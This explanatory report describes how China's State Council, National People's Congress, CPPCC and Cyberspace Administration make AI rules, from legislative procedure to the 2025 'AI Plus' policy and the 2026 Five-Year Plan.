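# How China's State Council, National People's Congress and CPPCC make AI rules

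## The bodies that make AI rules and the kinds of rule they make

China's national rules on artificial intelligence come from the State Council (the cabinet), the ministries and regulators around it, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature. The Communist Party directs all of them. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) advises on policy but does not make law. As of December 2026, China has no single AI statute. Companies instead face a few provisions in general laws, a larger number of ministry measures on matters such as recommendation algorithms and generated content, technical standards, and State Council plans that set targets for officials.

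The weight of each of these documents depends on who issued it and by what procedure. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which the National People's Congress passed in 2000 and last amended in March 2023, ranks the kinds of rule and sets most of the procedure for making each. Its Article 3 places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party.

### Who sits where

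The Party's top bodies are the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and its seven-member Standing Committee, which ranks above the rest of the Politburo. The Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, leads the Standing Committee. Neither body issues laws or regulations, and the Legislation Law gives neither the power to vote on them or sign them. They work through instructions and appointments. According to The Diplomat (2023), the Politburo and its Standing Committee approve a nominee for premier, the Party's larger Central Committee endorses the choice, and the NPC votes only after that. The Central Committee cleared Li Qiang in February 2023, and the NPC made him premier the next month.

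Li heads the State Council. Zhao Leji chairs the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates for most of the year. Wang Huning chairs the CPPCC. All three belong to the Politburo Standing Committee, and *Wang Huning stresses CPPCC's role as special consultative body* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives Wang's Party and CPPCC posts in the same sentence. Because the heads of the cabinet and the legislature both sit on this small committee, they can settle a dispute between their institutions there before either acts in public.

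The State Council, China's cabinet, is formally the executive arm of the legislature. *中华人民共和国国务院组织法(修订草案)* (2023), a draft revision of its organic law hosted by the NPC-tracking website NPC Observer, makes it answerable to the NPC and, between sessions, to the NPC Standing Committee. The draft also requires it to carry out the decisions of the Party's central leadership. The premier leads the State Council and handles much of its business at executive meetings with the vice-premiers, state councillors and secretary-general. At one such meeting in March 2026, the members divided up the year's main tasks and adopted a draft regulation on the agricultural census, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign channel. The State Council can make regulations, send bills to the legislature and overturn ministry rules, but it cannot pass laws. In the five years to 2025, it sent 60 bills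 to the NPC Standing Committee and made or revised regulations 165 times, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a news report of a Ministry of Justice briefing.

The full NPC started its current term with 2,977 deputies and meets for around ten days each March. It can amend the constitution, fill the top state posts, approve the budget and the national development plan, and pass what the constitution calls basic laws, on subjects such as crime, civil matters and the structure of the state. Formally, no other body outranks it, but it has never voted down an item on its agenda, and NPC Observer's *FAQs* accept the label "rubber stamp" as fair. At the March 2026 session, deputies approved the government's work report by 2,759 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The Supreme People's Court's report received the most votes against of the four work reports, at 44 (NPC Observer, 2026).

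The NPC Standing Committee passes most laws. It has 175 members, meets for a few days near the end of every second month, and also ratifies treaties and interprets laws. When the full NPC is not in session, the committee may amend the NPC's basic laws as long as it does not change their basic principles. NPC Observer considers it less of a rubber stamp than the full congress. An amendment to the Highway Law once failed to win a majority of its members, and the committee has quietly shelved four other bills. Drafts sometimes change substantially before they pass. For example, the final 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations was markedly milder than its original draft.

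Much of the Standing Committee's power lies with smaller groups. The Council of Chairpersons, 16 senior figures led by Zhao, sets the agenda, decides when to hold a vote and can submit bills itself. The Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff of more than 200, drafts the work plans and many important bills. The Constitution and Law Committee, made up of NPC deputies, is the only committee that has authority to revise every bill once it is on the agenda. This committee and the staff who work with it are therefore the first place to look for who can change the wording of an AI provision.

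The CPPCC has no comparable power. Members discussed the draft Five-Year Plan and draft laws at its annual session in March 2026, but the resolutions they approved concerned the CPPCC's own reports, its proposals and its political line, according to Global Times' *China's top political advisory body concludes annual session* (2026). They do not vote on the plan or on any law, and the CPPCC does not appear among the bodies entitled to submit a bill. Members can write proposals to government and Party bodies. They submitted 5,992 in the year before the session, of which the CPPCC accepted 5,061 for handling. The official response rate was 99.9 percent, but this measures replies and doesn't show how many proposals changed anything.

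### A regulator with two names

Most of China's binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which does not fit neatly into this scheme because it is both the national internet regulator and the office of a Party commission. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces the agency to a unit that the State Council set up in 2011 inside an information office, which was itself a Party propaganda office under a government name. In 2014 the Party formed a leading group on cybersecurity under Xi and merged the group's staff office with the internet unit. The State Council then put the reorganised agency in charge of online content nationwide through a notice, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014).

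In March 2018 the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the leading group into a permanent commission. The plan also moved a good deal of authority from the State Council to the Party. A companion notice from the State Council described the Cyberspace Administration as a single institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. Xi chairs the commission, which brings together the heads of the important Party and state bodies, the China scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo (2023, *In a League of Its Own*).

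The agency regularly uses both names. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, shows that the agency published draft measures on "digital virtual humans" on 3 April 2026 under its state name, the State Internet Information Office. The next day it issued a notice on tipping in livestreams under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

The Cyberspace Administration's double identity has raised the question of whether it can legally make binding departmental rules. That power used to belong to the State Council's own ministries and agencies, and DigiChina found reasons to doubt that the Administration was one of them. The statutes that give it powers refer to the agency and "State Council departments", where "other State Council departments" would be more natural if it were one. Yet it has issued departmental rules under its state name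 since 2017. The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law eased the problem by extending rulemaking power to other bodies "prescribed by law". NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. By the same reasoning, the Cyberspace Administration probably has a stronger legal basis for its rules than before, since it draws powers from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

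DigiChina found in 2022 that the agency did not publish an organisational chart, a budget or an annual rulemaking agenda, all of which ordinary ministries usually publish. The missing agenda is the main practical problem for AI companies, because an agenda would show them which rules are coming.

### The ranks of rule

The constitution ranks above all other rules. The Legislation Law ranks the rest, and each rule must conform to those above it.

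| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who signs it | Who can annul it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or NPC Standing Committee | President | The full NPC, for laws its Standing Committee made |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Premier | NPC Standing Committee |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or regulator, alone or with others | Head of the department | State Council |

Provinces and larger cities make local regulations too, which rank below administrative regulations.

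Only a law can create a crime or a penalty that restricts personal freedom, so a ministry cannot threaten prison on its own authority. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview from an association of privacy professionals, lists criminal liability among the risks of breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content, but that liability arises under the national data and cybersecurity statutes.

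Article 91 of the Legislation Law also bars a department from using a rule to cut people's rights or add to their duties unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, supplies the grounds. Regulators therefore need a higher-level legal basis for their AI rules, so even a short, vague sentence in a statute can matter a great deal. When several departments share responsibility for a subject, as they usually do for AI, they must make a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

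The NPC or its Standing Committee may also authorise the State Council to regulate, on a trial basis, part of a subject that would normally need a law. The authorisation generally lasts no more than five years, and the State Council can ask for a law once it has seen which rules work in practice. The authorisation cannot cover criminal punishment, detention or the judicial system.

Lower-level rules get less oversight. The State Council files its regulations with the NPC Standing Committee, and a citizen or company that thinks a regulation breaks the law may write in to recommend a review. Ministries file their rules with the State Council instead. *China's top legislature set to have sweeping power*, an article on the review system in the newsletter Pekingnology, also says that the legislature reviews State Council regulations but not ministry rules. Most binding AI rules are ministry rules,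 so the State Council is the body with the power to correct them.

Policy documents, with titles such as "opinion", "plan" or "notice", fall outside the ranking. They set goals for officials. A court cannot normally enforce them against a company, and DigiChina describes opinions and notices from administrative agencies as not legally enforceable. They can still direct a great deal of money and effort, because ministries and provincial governments take their tasks from them. The table also simplifies the boundary between these documents and formal rules, since a State Council "decision" or "order" can be the basis for a departmental rule without being a regulation itself.

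### How a bill becomes a law

A law usually begins as an entry in the five-year legislative plan that each NPC Standing Committee adopts. The current plan was published on 7 September 2023 and runs to 2028. It lists 79 projects in Category I and 51 in Category II, which ranks lower in priority or readiness (NPC Observer, 2023). Category III lists about a dozen topics for possible legislation, according to a longer NPC Observer (2023) analysis of the plan.

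Annual plans turn this into a work list. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative work plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills carried over from earlier deliberation and 19 for a first reading. It also lists preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies should research and draft, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. Legislation on the "healthy development" of AI is among these projects.

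The State Council also issues a yearly plan, and Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported that this plan and the NPC Standing Committee's were both released on 11 May 2026. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature and 24 regulations to make or revise, each with the ministry responsible for the draft. The preface mentions AI legislation, but none of the 38 numbered items covers it. The two plans are best read together. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, for instance, is on the State Council's list with the Ministry of Public Security as drafter, and on the NPC Standing Committee's list for a first reading. The Trademark Law is missing from the State Council's plan because it had already moved to the NPC Standing Committee, which lists it among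 the bills under deliberation.

A place among the numbered items in the State Council's annual legislative plan is a good sign that a text will follow, but absence from them is weaker evidence that it won't. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) checked the 2025 plan a year later and found that four of its 16 draft laws were still pending and that the government had carried seven of its 30 regulations into the new plan. The government had also issued a few regulations that the 2025 plan never mentioned. The law firm calls it the NPC Standing Committee's plan, but the items and drafting ministries it discusses are the State Council's.

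Drafting comes next and can take years. A ministry, an NPC special committee or the Legislative Affairs Commission normally leads, and the Legislation Law allows them to bring in outside experts or commission a draft from a research institution. The lead drafter repeatedly consults other departments and affected companies and revises the text. If the text comes from a ministry, the Ministry of Justice handles legal coordination and the State Council's executive meeting approves the draft before it goes to the legislature.

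The right to submit a bill to the NPC Standing Committee belongs to a short list:

- the Council of Chairpersons;
- the State Council, the Supreme People's Court, the country's top prosecution office, the Central Military Commission and the national anti-corruption commission;
- the NPC's special committees;
- any ten or more members of the Standing Committee acting together.

Thirty NPC deputies, or a delegation, may also submit a bill to the full congress, though such bills almost never reach its agenda. In the Standing Committee, the Council of Chairpersons decides when a bill comes up, and it can advise even the State Council to improve a bill first.

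A bill then normally goes through three readings at three separate sessions. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in small groups. The draft then goes out for public comment for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. The Constitution and Law Committee and the Legislative Affairs Commission collect the comments, rewrite the draft and bring the new version to the second reading, with a report on the main changes. The process repeats for the third reading, when the text should be nearly settled. NPC Observer found that 51 bills that took this route between 2018 and 2023 averaged about ten months from first reading to passage. The longest wait is usually between the first and second readings, because the Standing Committee's internal rules call for resolving the major issues by the second reading.

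A bill needs only two readings if the parties broadly agree on it. One reading is enough for a narrow bill or a partial amendment with the same level of agreement and, since 2023, for a bill in an "emergency situation", even without consensus. If a bill makes no progress for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation or, under another 2023 change, keep the bill under consideration.

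A bill passes if a majority of all Standing Committee members vote for it, which means 88 votes if every seat is filled. Absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The president then signs an order promulgating the law and cannot veto it.

Bills for the full NPC follow the same path with one more stage at the end. The Standing Committee deliberates first, usually twice in recent years, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). The deputies then see the text in March. The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law followed this process. According to NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Legislative Affairs Commission drafted it, the Council of Chairpersons submitted it, and the NPC passed it by 2,924 votes to 12, with 11 abstentions.

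Regulations and departmental rules need no vote in the legislature. For a regulation, a ministry or the State Council's legal staff writes the draft, the legal staff reviews it, the State Council adopts it and the premier signs it. In May 2026 Li signed revised procedures, in force since 1 July, that speed up regulations that are urgent, narrow and free of serious dispute (Xinhua, *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations*, 2026). For a departmental rule, a meeting of the ministry's leadership decides and the minister signs. That is a large part of why ministries have been able to regulate AI so quickly.

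### Where Party approval comes in

The steps in the Legislation Law do not include the most important approvals, which come from the Party. The Party's central leadership must approve the five-year plan before it is published. The State Council's annual plan seems to need the same approval. Table.Media's *State Council* (2026) described the 2026 plan as approved by government and Party, and techieray (2026), in the AI regulation newsletter *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, names the Central Committee as the approving body.

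The Party's role continues after planning. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan commits it to report to the Party centre and ask for instructions on major legislative matters the centre has decided and on major questions that come up during lawmaking. The plan also leaves room for unlisted bills needed to carry out the centre's decisions. When the Constitution and Law Committee revises a draft, it considers the views of both the Party leadership and the public. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC* (2022), the Party leadership has already given its instructions on a bill's key provisions by the time the bill reaches the full NPC, leaving little room for substantial change.

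Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the leadership overrules the drafters, because they see the revised text but rarely the instruction behind it. In 2012 *The Economist* wrote that the NPC Standing Committee often pushed back against the leadership. NPC Observer doubts that this is still true under Xi and thinks the committee is unlikely to depart from a decision the leadership has made. Ministries and companies can still argue over what the leadership has not decided, which probably includes most of the detail in an AI rule.

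The wording of a statute can sometimes be traced to Party documents. A late addition to the 2023 amendment requires legislative planners to prioritize "key, emerging, and foreign-related fields". NPC Observer traced this phrase to a 2021 plan on the rule of law and to the report of the Party's 20th congress, and it counts AI among the emerging fields.

### Safety, security and anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which causes problems in nearly every translated AI document because Chinese drafters do not have to specify which they mean. The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan uses it in the name of the Road Traffic Safety Law, where it concerns crashes, and in "national security", where it concerns threats to the state. ADVANT Nctm identified "high-level security" as one of the State Council's new priorities, and that term ranges from energy supply and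 cybersecurity to food, medicines and workplace accidents.

An English translation has to render the same Chinese phrase as either "AI safety" or "AI security". "AI safety" will remind many readers of models that malfunction or escape control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, leaked data or politically dangerous content. The Chinese may mean any or all of these. The surrounding sentence is usually a better guide than the translated title because it can show who is supposed to act and against what harm.

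### Judging the force of a document

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft on digital virtual humans, meaning computer-generated human figures, on 3 April 2026. Its full title, as listed by Han Kun Law Offices, translates as "Measures for the Administration of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment)".

The agency issued the document under its state name, so it was acting as a regulator, and the most it could make alone was a departmental rule. If it had used its Party name, as it did for the livestream notice a day later, the document would not have been a departmental rule.

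The word "Measures" (*banfa*) in a title suggests operative rules but does not determine their rank. The State Council's 2026 plan lists a revision of the "Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services" among its administrative regulations, which rank one level above departmental rules, because the State Council issues these Measures. The label "Draft for Comment" means that the text was not binding in April.

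Once a final version exists, the next check is how it was published. A departmental rule requires an order signed by the head of the department. On 1 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued measures on cybersecurity labels through a notice, which is a weaker form, even though the measures have the same kind of title as a departmental rule. A company regulated by all three departments would still be unwise to ignore them. The check after that, under Article 91, is which law or State Council document gives the department grounds to impose the duties in the text.

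The same checks sort the main AI documents in IAPP's overview. The NPC Standing Committee passed the October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, so they are law. Regulators issued the 2023 "Interim Measures" on generative AI, which fully bind companies despite their name. The labelling standard that took effect in September 2025 is a technical standard, outside the three ranks, but it is mandatory. A standards committee issued a governance framework the same month, which contains only recommendations. The State Council, the most senior administrative body, issued the "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, which aims for 90 percent AI penetration in key sectors by 2030. Because it is a plan, a company that never adopts AI breaks no law.

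## From a Politburo study session to the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on artificial intelligence. Four months later the State Council published its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, public services and government by 2035. Parts of the plan repeat Xi Jinping's speech at the session almost character for character. This fits the usual account of Chinese policymaking, in which the Politburo sets the direction and the State Council follows. But the State Council had already used the name "AI Plus" a year before the session, and much of Xi's language on risk had appeared earlier in government documents.

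### What a study session does

At a "collective study session", an expert lectures the Politburo on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The lecturer is usually an academic or a researcher at a state institute, though at a few sessions the members have reported to each other instead. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, noted in its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that sessions under Xi have taken place roughly every six weeks. The pace has since slowed, with only five sessions between May 2025 and April 2026 on the Party's own list. Of the 25 sessions listed since October 2022, only one was on AI, although sessions on online content in November 2025 and "future industries" in January 2026 covered related subjects.

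A study session produces no law or budget. Xinhua publishes a report that summarises Xi's speech paragraph by paragraph in carefully chosen phrases. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes a 2007 work by the scholar Yiyi Lu, who thought that besides teaching the leaders, the sessions send signals to lower officials, build agreement at the top, help put policies into practice and improve the leaders' image. A ministry official can learn from the Xinhua report which subjects the leadership ranks highly and which wording is safe to use. The report usually doesn't specify who has to do what by when, so another body has to write that down later.

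### The 2017 plan and the first AI session

The State Council had issued its New Generation AI Development Plan much earlier, in July 2017. The plan is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The targets for the core AI industry were more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the office that carried out the plan, and a committee of experts advised on it.

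The plan also set a timetable for AI law, with rules and ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the "initial establishment" of AI laws and regulations by 2025, and a more comprehensive system by 2030. Its section on risk was fairly detailed for 2017. The State Council wanted an early-warning mechanism for AI security monitoring, solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios, and evaluations that covered uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand a system's decisions). It wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way.

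The Politburo held its first study session on AI fifteen months later, on 31 October 2018. According to SCMP's *Develop and control*, it came after a Politburo meeting on the economy and the trade war with the United States. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who was already on the committee advising the government on carrying out the 2017 plan.

Xi's 2018 speech was mostly about development. He compared AI to the lead goose of a flock, wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and discussed uses from elder care to public security. Near the end, he briefly addressed risk, telling officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also called for more research on "legal, ethical, and social issues related to AI", and for laws and ethical principles to ensure its healthy development. The State Council's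 2017 plan contains nearly the same sentence. The Politburo was repeating the State Council, but the plan had itself been written to meet requirements from the Party's Central Committee.

Whether the State Council kept its promise of AI laws by 2025 depends on what counts as a law. The law firm HSF Kramer lists separate measures for algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media) and generative services, and these reasonably match the plan's promise of "initial establishment". The plan never promised a single statute, and the legislature passed no comprehensive AI law by the deadline. In August 2025 the State Council was still telling officials to advance AI legislation, which remains at the preparatory stage.

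### The Third Plenum's half-sentence on safety

The next major Party statement came in July 2024, when the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting the Party has often used to announce economic reforms. The resulting decision contains about 300 reforms to be completed by 2029. It mentions AI four times, according to *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a post by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Two of the mentions present AI as a growth industry and as a subject for international cooperation, and a third refers to generative AI in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion. The fourth is half a sentence calling for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

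The Chinese term, *anquan*, can mean "safety" or "security", and Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated the same words as an "AI security supervision system". The first half of the sentence concerns cybersecurity, which favours Bloomberg's choice. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy whom Bit Wise quotes, preferred "safety" and thought the line was the clearest sign yet that safety concerns had reached the top leadership. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) gives his reading some support, noting that Politburo members and prominent Chinese scientists had warned in the preceding months that AI could have disastrous effects on humanity. The half-sentence is too short to show which meaning the Party intended, and it may well have wanted both.

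On 19 July, the day after the plenum ended, the Party group inside the NPC Standing Committee met to study the decision and called for "solid steps" on its legislative tasks, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). The public could not read the decision until 21 July.

### What Xi said in April 2025

Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second AI session. The topic had shifted from the current state of AI and its trends in 2018 to strengthening AI's development and its *jianguan*, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "regulation" and CSET as "supervision".

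Development still took up most of the speech. Xi wanted the country to concentrate its resources on high-end chips and basic software, build AI hardware and software under China's own control, and support this work with tax policy, government procurement and intellectual property rules. He also admitted weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. That sentence appears in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which has the Chinese and English side by side, but it is missing from CSET's translation, so Xi sounds more confident there.

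This time, Xinhua's report included a separate paragraph on risk. Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He said officials should quickly write and improve laws, policies, application norms and ethical codes, and build a system for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The report does not specify what officials should monitor, what would count as an emergency or which agency would respond.

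### Eight specialists on one speech

DigiChina's *Forum* collected comments from eight specialists soon after the session, and they disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected "imminent regulatory action". He also saw it as a sign that influence was growing for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

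Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, agreed that the leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented" before. They also thought it unusual for such a high-level text to include a whole paragraph on safety. But they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. China's standards agencies already had detailed work plans, and Wagner and Zhou could not tell whether a signal from the leadership would make them work faster.

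Helen Toner of CSET mainly noticed how little had changed since earlier Party statements. Xinhua's report does not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner did not conclude that the leaders were unaware of recent developments, since regulators had been busy with generative AI. Still, her point weakens the reading of the speech as a warning about the most advanced models. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the Politburo discussed such risks but said this was unconfirmed.

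The other disagreement was about China's aims. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing wanted to win by getting AI into use across the economy and wasn't racing to build AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought China was responding directly to American chip controls and a US race towards AGI, and summed up the Politburo's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought officials would tolerate AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. The writer Kevin Neville warned against treating China as a special case, because governments everywhere were investing in AI under similar pressures.

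The policy that followed in August fits Loke's reading best. Its numerical targets are for how widely people use AI, and it has no target for AGI. Triolo's point about chips also holds up, since the policy supports breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters.

### From the speech to the "AI Plus" opinions

Premier Li Qiang chaired the State Council meeting that approved the policy on 31 July 2025, according to Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025). The text is dated 21 August and came out on 26 August. In it, the State Council (2025) sets goals for six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully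 entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The percentages are less exact than they sound, because the State Council does not say whether they refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. Its list of smart devices includes AI phones and computers, connected cars, home appliances and wearables, so people replacing their phones might account for a good part of the increase.

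Some of the tasks are more concrete. The State Council wants national pilot bases for AI applications, a better-connected national computing network, assessments of the risk to jobs, and universities that give students course credit for open-source work. It names only one agency to organise this work, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology had the equivalent job. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats "AI Plus" as a continuation of the 2017 strategy. The broad goal did continue, but the change of ministry suggests that by 2025 the State Council saw AI less as a research programme and more as a matter of economic planning.

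Other agencies got their tasks through later documents. Within days the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) issued a roadmap on funding and reforms that also aimed to prevent "disorderly competition", Zhu reported for the business news service Yicai in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration then wrote a plan for energy, with a first set of goals for 2027 (National Development and Reform Commission, 2025). In December eight bodies issued a plan for manufacturing, which CSET has also translated. Provinces and cities wrote their own plans. Chongqing's municipal government promised to pass the national target of 70 percent by 2026, a year early, and to pass 80 percent by 2027.

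Translators often put the same Chinese phrase into English in different ways, so it is safer to compare the speech with the Chinese text of the opinions.

| Xinhua's report of Xi's speech, April 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Build" a system for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | "Establish and improve" a system with the same three parts | Kept |
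| "Unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Hurry to write and improve laws, policies, norms and ethical codes | Improve laws and ethical codes; advance legislation on AI's healthy development | Urgency dropped, legislation added |
| Keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" | Same three adjectives, in the passage on global cooperation | Kept but moved |
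| AI "can be" an international public good | "Treat" AI as an international public good | Kept and made firmer |
| "Self-reliance"; hardware and software under China's own control | Support for AI chips and software, without either phrase | Aim partly kept, slogans dropped |
| AI education at all levels of schooling and for society as a whole | Same words | Kept |
| No specific technical faults | Black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias | Added |
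| No numbers | 70 percent by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 | Added |

The three-part monitoring phrase is the best evidence that the State Council's drafters worked from Xi's speech. Wagner and Zhou considered that exact wording new in April, and by August it was in the opinions, with its three parts in the same order. It appears in a passage on safety that is in some ways more useful than the speech, because it names faults that engineers can test for. The passage also calls for rules that vary with the type and level of risk, and for an "inclusive and prudent" approach, which in practice lets regulators be lenient with new products. It does not say which agency should run the monitoring system.

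The State Council probably left out "unprecedented" because it was writing for provincial officials whom it wanted to adopt AI faster, and a dramatic sentence about risk would not have helped. A retreat from Xi's warning is less likely, since the word appeared on 26 July in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued five days before Li's meeting approved "AI Plus".

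The published text does not name its drafters. The NDRC is the most likely drafter, since it coordinates the policy and explained it to the public. Its explanation again borrowed from the April report, in which Xi credited the leadership with improving "top-level design" and achieving an "overall, systematic leap" in China's AI strength. According to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, the NDRC used the same phrases to describe what the new opinions were meant to achieve. The State Council decided on the policy without a vote in the legislature.

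### Which ideas came before the session

The phrase "AI Plus" entered the premier's annual Government Work Report in March 2024, thirteen months before the April session. A Chinese electronics industry newspaper explained at the time that earlier work reports had mentioned AI mainly as something to research and develop, while the new phrase emphasized using it. Xinhua's report of the April session does not include the phrase.

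The idea then spread through the government. In December 2024 the Central Economic Work Conference, where Party and government leaders set the next year's economic priorities, called for an "AI Plus" initiative. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission cited that call in its drafting notes for a local plan on AI and new materials. In February 2025 Li chaired a State Council meeting that promoted "AI + consumption", Xinhua reported. In the 2025 Government Work Report, the government promised to continue the initiative, according to SESEC's *China Approves “AI +” Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025). On 19 April, six days before the Politburo met, Guangdong's provincial AI office published a list of 30 types of "AI Plus" application in manufacturing, education, health care and safety.

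The monitoring system has a longer history. Besides the early-warning mechanism in the 2017 plan, Wagner and Zhou found similar ones in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the idea from either document or from the officials who wrote them. Singer also traced Xi's description of AI as a public good to the Venice Statement, which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in 2024. That is possible, but "public good" is a common phrase in diplomacy, so its appearance in both texts is weak evidence that one drew on the other.

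The State Council was only partly following the Politburo's lead on "AI Plus". It had already promised the policy in two work reports before the Politburo's April 2025 study session, and would probably have written some version of it anyway. The session added Xi's authority and a set of phrases, several of which the drafters copied. It probably also made the safety passage harder to leave out of a document about growth.

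However, published documents can show only that ministries and experts had an idea before Xi voiced it in public, not that they had it before he or his colleagues did. Party leaders could have discussed "AI Plus" privately before March 2024, and the Central Economic Work Conference shows that they had endorsed it by that December.

The Party has since begun using the State Council's name "AI Plus" in its own documents. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the same wording, and the CPPCC held a meeting on "AI Plus" that year. At an ordinary meeting on the economy on 30 July 2026, the Politburo called on officials to "deeply implement the AI Plus Initiative" and to improve the governance system for AI, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026).

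## The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, in which all three bodies took part

China has set its main economic and social goals in five-year plans since 1953. The State Council drafted the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The CPPCC and the NPC then discussed it, and it passed on 12 March 2026. The draft and the adopted text are both public, and they show that the March session changed the passages on AI very little. The Party had started the process five months earlier.

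### From the Party's recommendations to the vote

The Central Committee met in Beijing from 20 to 23 October 2025, with 168 full members and 147 alternates present. According to the meeting's communiqué, the Politburo presided, Xi Jinping explained a discussion draft of recommendations for the plan, and the committee adopted them. Speaking to the meeting on the Politburo's behalf, Xi called the recommendations the programmatic document for the next five years.

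The State Council then wrote the plan, and its opening pages closely follow the Party's text. In the recommendations, the CPC Central Committee (2025) wrote that national security capacity had improved, social governance had become more effective and society had remained stable. The adopted plan repeats this sentence and inserts a clause about a grain harvest of 1.4 trillion jin (700 million tonnes). Other nearby sentences also repeat the Party's words and then add a statistic. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, notes that the Central Committee's guidelines rest on priorities the leadership had set at earlier meetings.

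Premier Li Qiang opened his annual work report on 5 March by submitting it to the NPC deputies for deliberation and asking the CPPCC members for comments. NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), the planning ministry's report on the past year's development plan and the next one, used nearly the same wording. Both reports carried a notice that the authoritative version would be the one the session passed and Xinhua published, so the government at least allowed for changes.

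The NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee reviewed the plan before the vote. Changhao (2026), in NPC Observer's newsletter, records 2,758 votes in favour, 1 against and 2 abstentions, with 1 deputy not voting. The budget received 11 votes against. Deputies voted on the plan as a whole, so they could not reject its AI provisions separately. WilmerHale's *China's 2026 Two Sessions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the senior Party leadership had largely settled the priorities beforehand.

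### A law that includes the Party's step

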